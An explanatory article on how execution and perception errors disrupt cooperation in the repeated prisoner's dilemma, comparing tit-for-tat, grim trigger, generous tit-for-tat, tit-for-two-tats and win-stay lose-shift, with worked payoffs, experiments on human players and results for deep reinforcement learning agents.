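# Noise, forgiveness and punishment severity in reciprocal learning agents

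## Repeated dilemmas, reciprocity and how one error spreads

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have long used the game to model cooperation between self-interested parties. The usual solution to the dilemma is to repeat the game, because players who expect to meet again can cooperate with partners who cooperate and punish those who defect, which game theorists call direct reciprocity.

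Reciprocity depends on each player seeing what the other did, and on the other having meant to do it. If one player defects by accident, the partner may reasonably punish the defection. The first player may then retaliate, and two players who both wanted to cooperate can keep hurting each other for a long time. Since the 1980s, game theorists have proposed ways to stop this, such as forgiving some fraction of defections or accepting punishment for one's own mistakes. The problem is harder for agents trained with deep reinforcement learning, which have to estimate whether their partner defected before they can decide how long to punish and how to return to cooperation.

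### The game, played once and played again

The table gives the standard payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. So in a single round each player should defect, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A prisoner's dilemma also requires mutual cooperation to earn more than taking turns exploiting each other. Here turn-taking gives each player 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5, which is less than 3. An accidental feud between two reciprocators follows this pattern, so the first loss from an error is the drop from 3 to an average of 2.5 per round.

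In the repeated game, the players meet round after round, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 sets how much the next round counts relative to the present one. This factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. A payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, or 30 when δ = 0.9.

A strategy is a rule that determines what a player does after any history of play. Some of the best-known strategies need almost no memory. "Always defect" needs none. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects in every later round, so a player using it only needs to remember whether the partner has ever defected.

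Both tit-for-tat and grim trigger can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish partner. With δ = 0.9, a partner who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation yields about 26, and steady cooperation yields 30. Nothing beats steady cooperation against tit-for-tat as long as δ is at least 2/3. Against grim trigger, δ only has to be at least 1/2, because a partner who defects can never restore cooperation. Harsh punishment can therefore sustain cooperation with less patient partners, though this calculation assumes that nobody ever makes a mistake.

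### Slips and misreadings

Two firms agree to send each other a file every day. One morning the first firm's server crashes before sending its file. This is an execution error, because the firm meant to cooperate but in effect defected, and both firms know that no file was sent. On another morning the file arrives, but the second firm's spam filter blocks it. This is a perception error. The sender records cooperation while the receiver records a defection, so their records of the history differ from then on.

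The usual model of execution error flips each player's intended move independently with probability ε. Flips go in both directions, so a player who means to defect will sometimes cooperate by accident. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) uses this model with ε below one half and the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Another side of Tit For Tat* (Glynatsi, 2017) shows a ten-round match at ε = 0.1 in which an unconditional cooperator defects three times and an unconditional defector cooperates once.

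The two errors differ in whether the punished player can know what went wrong. After an execution error, that player saw its own mistake and could in principle accept the punishment as deserved. After a perception error, it has no record of defecting, so the punishment looks like an unprovoked attack.

### Learning agents, and games without a move called "defect"

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its environment, acts and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Many of these ideas have counterparts in game theory, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) sets out in detail in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* A policy corresponds to a strategy, for example, and both fields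 discount the future, with the discount factor written as δ in the standard game theory text and as γ in reinforcement learning.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, given both players' policies. The Q function gives the expected total if the agent takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, δ is 0.9, the last round was mutual cooperation, and the agent's policy is to cooperate. The Q value of cooperating is then 30. Defecting once earns 5 now, 0 in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then the usual 30 discounted over two rounds (24.3), for a Q value of 29.3. Cooperating is better by only 0.7, so an agent whose estimates are off by three per cent could easily make the wrong choice.

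The prisoner's dilemma has one situation and two labelled moves. A Markov game generalises it to a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions, and a reward function for each player. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a Markov game called Coins, in which two players move around a five-by-five board where coins of two colours appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players do best jointly if each collects only their own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin.

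In Coins, cooperation and defection are patterns of behaviour rather than single actions. A step to the left may be part of fetching one's own coin or stealing the partner's, depending on where the coins lie and what the player does next. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore used training to obtain a defecting policy and a cooperative one. Agents rewarded with their own points learned to grab coins of every colour, while agents rewarded with the sum of both players' points learned to leave the partner's coins alone. A reciprocal agent such as their amTFT switches between the two policies.

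An agent needs some memory to switch sensibly between cooperating and defecting. The current board or video game frame does not show how the partner behaved a minute ago, so a policy that reacts only to it cannot reward past cooperation. But memory is not enough, because, as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium when both can remember, and agents trained against each other for their own reward may well settle there.

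A partner that is also learning adds a further difficulty. Researchers commonly treat the other player as part of the environment and apply a single-agent learning method. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is correct if the other player's policy stays fixed, but fails when both players are changing at once. Noise makes the failure worse. If an agent treats an accidental defection as deliberate, it changes its behaviour and its partner adapts to the change, so the accident alters both policies. Mahadew and Shock attribute part of the problem to how researchers usually set up the learning problem. If the state consists of the moves as executed, the agent cannot represent the possibility that its partner meant to cooperate but defected by mistake, and they argue that it therefore retaliates too much.

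### Errors that deep agents add

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to approximate policies and values in games with too many states to list. The networks introduce a new source of mistakes, which occur even when both players act as they intend and see everything that happens.

The most obvious source of noise is estimation error. To judge whether a partner's step was a defection, an agent may compare the partner's expected reward after that step with its expected reward after the step that the cooperative policy would have chosen. Both figures are estimates, and if the first is slightly too high, a cooperative step looks like a small defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich found it difficult in practice to rely on a learned Q function for this comparison, because any bias in it accumulates from one step to the next. They instead simulated many continuations of the game, which takes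 much more computing time.

Chance in the game has a similar effect. Coins appear at random, so an agent will sometimes collect few coins while its partner collects many, even when the partner is cooperating perfectly. An agent that judges its partner by incoming rewards, as the 2017 agent CCC does with its own total, has to work out whether low rewards are due to bad luck or to the partner defecting.

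Partners may also cooperate in different ways. If a player's coin lies diagonally across the board, going up and then right works as well as going right and then up. An agent that was trained to take one route and checks its partner's actions against its own policy will count the other route as a deviation. Lerer and Peysakhovich call policies that differ only in this way outcome-equivalent. They measure defection by its effect on rewards rather than by the actions themselves, so an equivalent policy should not, on average, register as a deviation.

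A false alarm occurs when an agent wrongly classifies a cooperating partner as having defected, and a missed defection occurs when it fails to detect that its partner is defecting. A false alarm resembles a perception error in the simple game because the partner has no information about the error. But the simple model treats errors as independent, whereas a network that misclassifies a state will tend to repeat the mistake whenever that state recurs.

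### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

The damage from one error is easiest to calculate in the simple game, where players know which move is cooperation and which is defection. Players A and B both use tit-for-tat and have been cooperating. In round 2, A defects by accident.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | C | D (slip) | C | D | C | D |
| **B's move** | C | C | D | C | D | C |
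| **Payoffs to A, B** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. In round 4 they switch roles. Each defection after the first correctly applies the rule to the partner's last move, and the rule gives neither player a reason to stop. A retaliation spiral is a run of punishments like this, in which each provokes the next and all trace back to a single error. While it lasts, each player averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

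Only another error can end the feud. In each round one player is due to defect and the other to cooperate, and the feud ends if exactly one of them errs. The chance of this is 2ε(1 − ε), or roughly 2ε, so the feud lasts about 1/(2ε) rounds on average, or 50 rounds at an error rate of 1%. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) makes the general point that players whose rules trap them in a loop escape through errors, on a time scale proportional to one over the error rate.

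The error that ends the feud is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If the player who was due to retaliate cooperates by accident, both players have just cooperated, and they keep cooperating. If the player who was due to cooperate defects by accident, both have just defected, and they keep defecting, earning 1 point each per round. Mutual defection also lasts about 50 rounds at ε = 1%, and the slip that ends it usually leads back into the alternating feud. On average, the players take about 150 rounds to get from the first slip back to mutual cooperation. That lasts only about 50 rounds before one of them slips again, so they spend a quarter of their time cooperating with each other.

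There is a neater way to get the long-run figures. A's move in round 100 is a copy of B's move in round 99, which is a copy of A's move in round 98, and so on back to the opening. Every step in this chain has a probability ε of flipping the move. The chance that a player cooperates in round n is therefore

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

At ε = 1%, the probability of cooperation is 68% in round 50, 57% in round 100 and 51% in round 200. It settles at 50% for any error rate above zero. The moves that A and B make in the same round belong to separate chains with independent errors, so in the long run the four possible outcomes are equally common. Each player therefore averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. The same arithmetic covers perception errors, because a tit-for-tat player makes the same move whether it misreads the other player's last move or miscopies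 it.

The size of ε drops out because errors both start feuds and end them. Halving the error rate makes feuds start half as often but last twice as long. The exact loss depends on the payoffs. In a simpler version of the dilemma, where cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (2017) puts the average payoff at (b − c)/2 for any positive error rate, half of what two error-free cooperators each get.

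The long run can take many rounds to reach, however, and until then the size of ε matters. Players who start out cooperating, with δ = 0.99 and errors at 1%, can expect a discounted average of about 2.53 a round. With errors at one in ten thousand they can expect 2.99, because the first error will probably come so late that the discounted payoffs after it count for little. So the collapse to 2.25 applies to relationships that are long compared with the time between errors. An automated agent that interacts thousands of times a day will reach that point much sooner than two governments that negotiate once a year.

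### Two grim players, and the value of not punishing at all

When two grim-trigger players meet, one slip leads to permanent mutual defection rather than a feud. After A slips, B defects for good, and A sees this one round later and does the same. Since either player can slip, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds at ε = 1%. Later errors don't undo it, because an accidental cooperation does not reset the trigger. From then on, each player earns 1 point per round from mutual defection, plus a little from occasional accidental cooperation.

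| Both players use | Payoff per round, no errors | Long-run payoff, ε = 1% | Long-run share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2.99 | 99% |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 | 50% |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1.03 | 1% |
| Always defect | 1 | 1.03 | 1% |

Discounting at δ = 0.99 narrows the gap, but the grim pair still averages only about 1.7, against 2.53 for tit-for-tat. Harsher punishment looked like an advantage when the only concern was deterring cheats, but it is a disadvantage once some defections are accidental. Errors of this size barely reduce the payoffs of unconditional cooperators, but a partner who always defects can reduce those payoffs to almost nothing. A remedy for noise has to bring payoffs close to the top row of the table without letting such a partner exploit it.

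Deep agents can reach the third row with no added noise. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a grim agent for Coins that switched permanently to its defecting policy as soon as its partner took any action other than the one its own cooperative policy prescribed. Two such agents averaged 2 points each per game, the same as two agents using the defecting policy, while two using the cooperative policy averaged 68. In a version of the video game Pong altered so that a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, the grim agents again matched the defectors, at −7 each, compared with −1 for the cooperators. The grim agents had cooperative policies but almost never used them, because in a game with so many small choices, a partner is almost certain to depart from the prescribed action early.

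### What the tournaments showed, and what Molander added

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants submitted programs, every program played every other, and the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63 strategies. Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. The tournaments carried out each move exactly as the program chose it.

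Retaliation spirals still occurred. An entry called Joss played tit-for-tat but answered cooperation with defection one time in ten. In a match against tit-for-tat, Joss's defection on move 6 led the two to take turns defecting, and another on move 25 led both to defect for the rest of the 200 moves. Tit-for-tat scored 236 and Joss 241, while steady cooperation would have given each 600. Joss defected on purpose, but tit-for-tat responds to accidental defections in the same way.

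Axelrod also replayed the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread each move. Players defected much more often, but tit-for-tat still came first. He attributed its win to the other entries, many of which were less forgiving and had more trouble ending a run of retaliation.

The calculation above reproduces a result from Molander (1985), who showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels. Glynatsi later checked this claim by simulating 500-round matches across a range of noise levels, and found that tit-for-tat scores about the same against itself as against a player who chooses at random.

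Molander's result and Axelrod's noisy replay are compatible. A tournament ranks strategies against a particular field, so a strategy can lose a lot to noise and still win if its rivals lose more. The matches were also too short for scores to fall to the long-run average of 2.25. Over 200 rounds at a 1% error rate, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.46. The field mattered even without noise. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions. Another 31% went to an entry by Otto Borufsen that behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping alternating defections and mutual defection. After adding newer strategies, Knight and colleagues concluded that the original line-up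 had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well once there was noise.

Molander also proposed a remedy, in which a tit-for-tat player sometimes cooperates after a defection, whatever its cause, and showed that this does not leave the player open to exploitation. The strategy is now called generous tit-for-tat.

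## Generosity: how often to forgive a defection

Generous tit-for-tat differs from tit-for-tat only after its partner defects, when it cooperates with probability q (the forgiveness rate) and retaliates otherwise. It is ordinary tit-for-tat when q is 0 and unconditional cooperation when q is 1. Forgiving a fixed share of defections is enough to make feuds die out, but if q is too high, partners will start defecting on purpose.

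### The highest safe forgiveness rate

Suppose nobody makes errors and the game lasts long enough that discounting does not matter. A generous player responds only to its partner's last move, so the partner has three plans worth comparing: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two.

Against a generous player that forgives a defection with probability q, always cooperating earns 3 per round. Always defecting earns 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it retaliates, for an average of 1 + 4q, which exceeds 3 when q is above 1/2. A partner that alternates earns 5 in the round when it defects. In the next round it cooperates, earning 3 if the generous player forgives the defection and 0 if not. Its average is (5 + 3q)/2, which exceeds 3 when q is above 1/3. Because this is the lower of the two thresholds, 1/3 is the highest q at which the partner cannot gain by defecting.

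The same two comparisons give the limit for any prisoner's dilemma. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The highest safe q is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The first expression rules out alternation and the second rules out steady defection. The software library egttools uses this formula to set q in its version of generous tit-for-tat.

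In the simplified game, where a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, both expressions reduce to 1 − c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show why in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. The partner's incentive to cooperate depends on how much more likely the generous player is to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection. This difference is 1 − q, so each time the partner cooperates, it loses c and gains b(1 − q) on average. Cooperating therefore benefits the partner as long as q is below 1 − c/b. A generous player can forgive up to half of all defections if b is twice c, and up to three quarters if b is four times c.

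At the limit, the partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so a cautious player would forgive slightly less often. The limit falls if the partner is impatient, because retaliation comes a round later than the gain from defecting. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the limit drops from 0.33 to 0.26 at δ = 0.9. It reaches zero at δ = 2/3, because even tit-for-tat only just deters defection at that value.

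### What forgiveness gains and what it costs

Take two generous players with q = 1/3 and execution errors at ε = 1%. After a cooperation, each cooperates 99% of the time. After a defection, each cooperates if it decides to forgive and makes no error, or if it decides to retaliate and slips, which adds up to 1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01, or about 0.337. If x is the long-run share of cooperative moves, then

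x = 0.99x + 0.337(1 − x),

which gives x = 97.1%. Each player earns about 2.97 per round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2.25, so generosity recovers almost everything that they lose.

The improvement comes from feuds ending sooner. A slip provokes retaliation with probability 2/3, the retaliation provokes another with probability 2/3, and so on, so a slip leads to three defections on average, counting the slip itself. For any q, the long-run share of defections is ε/(q + 2ε(1 − q)), which is one half when q = 0 and roughly ε/q when q is much larger than ε.

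The table shows how results change with q at ε = 1%, both between two generous players and against a partner who always tries to defect.

| Forgiveness rate q | Cooperation between two such players | Payoff to each | Payoff to an unconditional defector | Generous player's payoff against that defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 2.25 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 2.91 | 1.46 | 0.92 |
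| 0.2 | 95% | 2.95 | 1.84 | 0.82 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2.98 | 3.00 | 0.53 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 99% | 2.99 | 4.94 | 0.04 |

An unconditional defector earns 2.36 per round against a player with q = 1/3, more than twice what it would earn against tit-for-tat. It would earn still more, 2.97, by cooperating. Molander could therefore say that generosity carries no risk of exploitation, in the sense that a partner that responds to incentives has no reason to defect. But a partner that defects regardless earns more than three times as much as the generous player.

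The table also shows most of the benefit comes from the first small amount of forgiveness. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.66 to the payoff between two generous players, and raising it from 0.1 to 1/3 adds only 0.06. A generous player's loss against a defector, however, rises steadily with q.

Generosity also works against perception errors, and neither player needs to know who was at fault. Two players with q = 1/3 cooperate about 98% of the time if each misreads 1% of the other's moves instead of making execution errors.

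### How generous players get a foothold

A strategy that does well against copies of itself may still fail when it is rare. In 1992, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations of 100 reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move, and let the more successful ones spread. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's summary, these populations usually ended up always defecting, but occasionally tit-for-tat gained ground first, which allowed generous tit-for-tat to follow and keep defectors out. Sigmund told Discover magazine that he did not want to suggest generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

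The payoffs at ε = 1% show why tit-for-tat has to spread before generosity can. Among defectors, who earn 1.03 from each other, a generous player earns only 0.69 and disappears. Tit-for-tat earns 1.02, almost as much as the defectors, and gains whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player. Once tit-for-tat is common, a generous player earns 2.92 against it while tit-for-tat players earn 2.25 from each other, so generosity spreads. Defectors then can't return, because they earn 2.36 against generous players, who earn 2.97 from each other.

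But generous populations may not last. Wolfe and Plotkin report that when Imhof and Nowak added mutation to the model, populations cycled endlessly between cooperative and uncooperative phases. A likely reason is that unconditional cooperators also earn 2.97 against generous players, so they can become common, and defectors can then exploit them. These models rely on imitation and selection, so agents that adjust their own strategies may behave differently. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, such agents approached generous tit-for-tat only if their learning rates varied enough.

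### Leniency: waiting for a second defection

Leniency means waiting for more than one defection before punishing. The standard example is tit-for-two-tats, which defects if and only if its partner defected in both of the last two rounds. Generous tit-for-tat instead forgives each defection with probability q, so when q = 1/3 it retaliates against a first defection with probability 2/3.

Two tit-for-two-tats players ignore each other's isolated slips. One retaliates only if the other slips twice in a row, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds at ε = 1%, so their payoffs are almost the same as those of unconditional cooperators. The two strategies have different weaknesses, as the partner's long-run payoffs without errors show.

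| Partner's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | Against tit-for-two-tats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Alternate | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

Tit-for-two-tats loses almost nothing to a partner that always defects, but it never punishes one that alternates between cooperating and defecting. The alternator earns 4 per round, while tit-for-two-tats earns 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat loses more to the unconditional defector, but an alternator gains nothing by defecting against it. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes tit-for-two-tats as more forgiving than tit-for-tat under noise while still resistant to exploitation. That resistance holds only against partners that haven't learned they can defect every other round without being punished.

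The same paper suggests a practical reason why theorists have paid less attention to lenient strategies, which is that the number of possible rules grows rapidly as they look back further. There are 2⁴, or 16, deterministic rules that look back one round, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, that look back two.

### What people do when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people respond to defections that may be accidental. They had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money in 2009 and 2010. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and the average game lasted about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate and were told when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only their partner's executed move.

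A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. Universal defection was the only equilibrium when the benefit was 3, while the three larger benefits could support cooperation. Two further treatments used a benefit of 8, one with an error rate of 1/16 and the other with no errors.

In noisy games where payoffs supported cooperation, players cooperated 63–77% of the time straight after their partner's first defection. The figure was 13–42% in comparable games without noise, which included the no-error treatment and two earlier experiments. The earlier experiments also differed in other ways, so the cleanest comparison is between treatments with the same payoffs. With the highest benefit, 42% cooperated after a first defection without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16, and 66% at 1/8. Many participants said afterwards that they had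 given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies participants used. With errors at 1/8 and payoffs that supported cooperation, 60–63% of players used lenient strategies and 6–9% used tit-for-tat. Some lenient players were still unforgiving, waiting for two or three bad rounds and then defecting for the rest of the game. Willingness to return to cooperation is a separate trait from leniency, and it was less common. In these treatments, only 18–33% of players went back to cooperating in the round after they first punished their partner. The share rose to 47% at the lower error rate.

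A player who forgives at random can look like one who counts defections. When Fudenberg and colleagues applied their estimation method to simulated generous players, it classified them as playing tit-for-three-tats. They then extended the method to include random forgiveness, and most of the leniency still appeared to come from players who remembered more than one round. They call this extension a first step, but in a separate test, players also responded to what their partner had done two rounds earlier. The human players therefore seem to have dealt with noise mainly by waiting for more evidence, which generous tit-for-tat doesn't do.

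Against the strategies that others were using in the highest-benefit treatment, the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats would have earned an average of 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for unconditional defection. In the lowest-benefit treatment, unconditional defection earned the most. A player who alternated between cooperating and defecting could have exploited a population of tit-for-two-tats players in every treatment, but almost nobody tried it. In the highest-benefit treatment, the best exploitative strategy considered would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative one. Participants had little chance of discovering it in a 90-minute session, though a program that trains over millions of games might well find it.

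### Generosity in a mixed field

Strategies designed for one opponent can do badly against a varied field. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore tested generous tit-for-tat against the 63 strategies from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1% chance of error on each move. They found it highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment for its own errors, did even better.

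One generous player is enough to end most feuds. At ε = 1%, a player with q = 1/3 earns 2.92 per round against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, slightly less than its partner's 2.97 but much more than the 2.25 it would earn by playing tit-for-tat itself. The second-tournament strategies were written for a game without errors, so many of them needed a partner who would end a feud. When partners can do this themselves, extra generosity gains less and still loses just as much against defectors.

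More recent tournaments give generosity qualified support. When Knight and colleagues repeated the second tournament with 1% noise, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and the new winner cooperated only 61% of the time, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. They concluded that players should be generous in noisy settings but should also adjust to how cooperative the other players are. When they added newer strategies to the original entries, generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.33 came third, just ahead of tit-for-tat, but that tournament had no noise and a mostly cooperative field, so there were few defectors to exploit its generosity.

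### The trouble with a fixed rate

Hutter (2023) writes in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generous tit-for-tat cooperates with copies of itself despite noise and makes cooperation the best reply. However, it cannot adapt to its partner. It treats a partner's first defection in a thousand rounds the same as the thousandth defection in a row.

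How much this matters depends on the mix of partners. Suppose some partners always defect and the rest use the same generous strategy as the player. The first table implies that q = 1/3 does better than q = 0.1 if fewer than about one in five partners are defectors, and worse if there are more. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for games in which players take turns. Forgiveness was essential when there was noise, but it failed when exploiters dominated the population or cooperation was worth too little.

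The right q also depends on the error rate. More errors cause more feuds that need forgiving, but they also make the generous player's responses depend less on what its partner intends, so the partner has less reason to cooperate. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the highest safe q falls from 0.333 without errors to 0.325 at ε = 1% and 0.23 at ε = 10%. It reaches zero at about 22%, where even tit-for-tat no longer deters defection. If a player keeps q at 1/3 when the error rate is 10%, its partner earns 2.82 per round by trying to alternate and 2.72 by trying to cooperate. This may be part of why Fudenberg and colleagues saw somewhat less leniency at an error rate of 1/8 than at 1/16, a difference that surprised them and was only marginally significant.

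When errors are rare, q = 1/3 is far more generous than necessary. At one error in 10,000 moves, forgiving 1% of defections is enough for two players to cooperate 99% of the time. A sensible q is therefore several times the error rate and comfortably below the limit, but the formula gives only the limit. Players need to be more forgiving when they play several games at once and what happens in one affects their behaviour in another, as Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*.

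Hutter's alternative forgives defections only as often as noise would explain them. The player starts with tit-for-tat and counts how often its partner defects after the player has cooperated. If the partner always means to reward cooperation, the expected number of such defections after N cooperations is εN, with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)N), which the rule raises to 1 if it is smaller. After at least five cooperations, the player forgives every defection as long as the count is less than two standard deviations above the expected number. At ε = 1%, the player tolerates up to 4 unprovoked defections in 200 rounds of cooperation and up to 16 in 1,000. If the count goes higher, it returns to tit-for-tat.

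This rule loses very little to an unconditional defector, because the player rarely cooperates and the count soon looks suspicious. Hutter tested it against 239 strategies at noise levels from 0 to 10%, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. It beat generous and contrite tit-for-tat, especially when noise was strong. It did worse than the best strategies in the field, some of which model their opponent and exploit it where they can.

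The rule has drawbacks. The player needs to know the error rate, or estimate it by checking how often its own moves come out as intended. The rule also lets a partner use past cooperation to defect unpunished. After 1,000 cooperations and the expected 10 accidents, a partner could do so about six times in a row. Hutter points out that the share of defections forgiven in this way shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, so it barely affects the long-run average. That is less reassuring if a few well-timed defections can do serious damage. The agent in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* takes the more ambitious approach of inferring what kind of partner it is facing, and it often recognises selfish players after only a few interactions.

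## Win-stay lose-shift and contrition: rules that repair errors

Generous tit-for-tat and Hutter's rule stop feuds by overlooking some of the partner's defections. A player can also stop a feud by taking its own last move into account. Tit-for-tat ignores that move, so it treats a defection it provoked like an unprovoked one. Win-stay lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat avoid this. Two players who share either rule repair a slip within two rounds, without random forgiveness.

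### Win-stay lose-shift

A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates when both players made the same move in the last round and defects when they didn't. The rule is also called Pavlov because it resembles conditioning. *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) studied a family of such strategies, which adapt to reward and punishment much as many animals do. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported that the rule was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations.

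Suppose A and B both use it, and A slips in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | C | D (slip) | D | C |
| **B's move** | C | C | D | C |
| **Payoffs to A, B** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A earned 5 in round 2, so it defects again, while B earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 in round 3, so both return to cooperation in round 4. The pair loses 5 points in total from the slip, 1 in round 2 and 4 in round 3. With execution errors at ε = 1%, two such players cooperate 97% of the time and earn 2.95 each per round, slightly less than the 2.97 of two generous players with q = 1/3.

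The same steps repair a perception error. If A misreads B's cooperation in round 2 as a defection, A believes it earned 0 and defects in round 3, while B cooperates. Both players then see the same outcome in round 3 as if A had defected by mistake. They both defect in round 4 and cooperate in round 5, even if A never discovers that it misread B's move.

The repair depends on the partner using the same rule. Against tit-for-tat, one slip starts a three-round cycle in which the win-stay lose-shift player earns 5, then 1, then 0. Only another error ends the cycle. In the long run both players average 2.25, no better than two tit-for-tat players. Hutter notes that win-stay lose-shift also performed poorly in Wu and Axelrod's noisy test against the second-tournament strategies.

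Win-stay lose-shift also stops correcting errors when the players take turns instead of moving at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that, when players alternate, every stable cooperative rule with a one-round memory has to randomise, cooperating after mutual defection with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate.

### The weakness against constant defectors

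Against a partner that always defects, a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates and earns 0, switches to defection and earns 1, then switches back. It therefore cooperates every other round and averages 0.5. The defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as the reward for mutual cooperation.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, show that the rule can hold out against constant defectors only if mutual cooperation earns more than this average. In the usual notation, the condition is

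2R > T + P.

With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, both sides equal 6, so the standard payoffs are a borderline case. The table above shows the same tie. A earned 6 points over rounds 2 and 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, and only B lost points from A's slip.

Errors and impatience both break the tie in the defector's favour. At ε = 1%, a constant defector earns 2.985 per round against a win-stay lose-shift player, while another win-stay lose-shift player earns 2.951. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) explains that if players discount the future, the stability condition becomes T + δP < R + δR. With the payoffs here, that is 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which is false for every δ below 1. At δ = 0.9, constant defection earns 31.1 in total and steady cooperation earns 30. If T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, were 4.5 instead of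 5, the defector would average 2.75 and a patient partner would do better to cooperate.

In the simplified game with cost c and benefit b, the condition is that b exceeds 2c. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) compared all 16 deterministic rules with a one-round memory in this game, with rare execution errors. Only win-stay lose-shift both sustained cooperation and was the best reply to itself, and this held only when b was at least 2c. The best reply to tit-for-tat was unconditional cooperation, which defectors can then exploit.

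Unlike generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift addresses that second problem. After accidentally defecting on an unconditional cooperator, a win-stay lose-shift player earns 5 and keeps defecting until another error occurs. The unconditional cooperator averages only about 1.5 against it, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread through the population and make it vulnerable to defectors. This exploits a harmless partner, but it helps keep a cooperative population stable.

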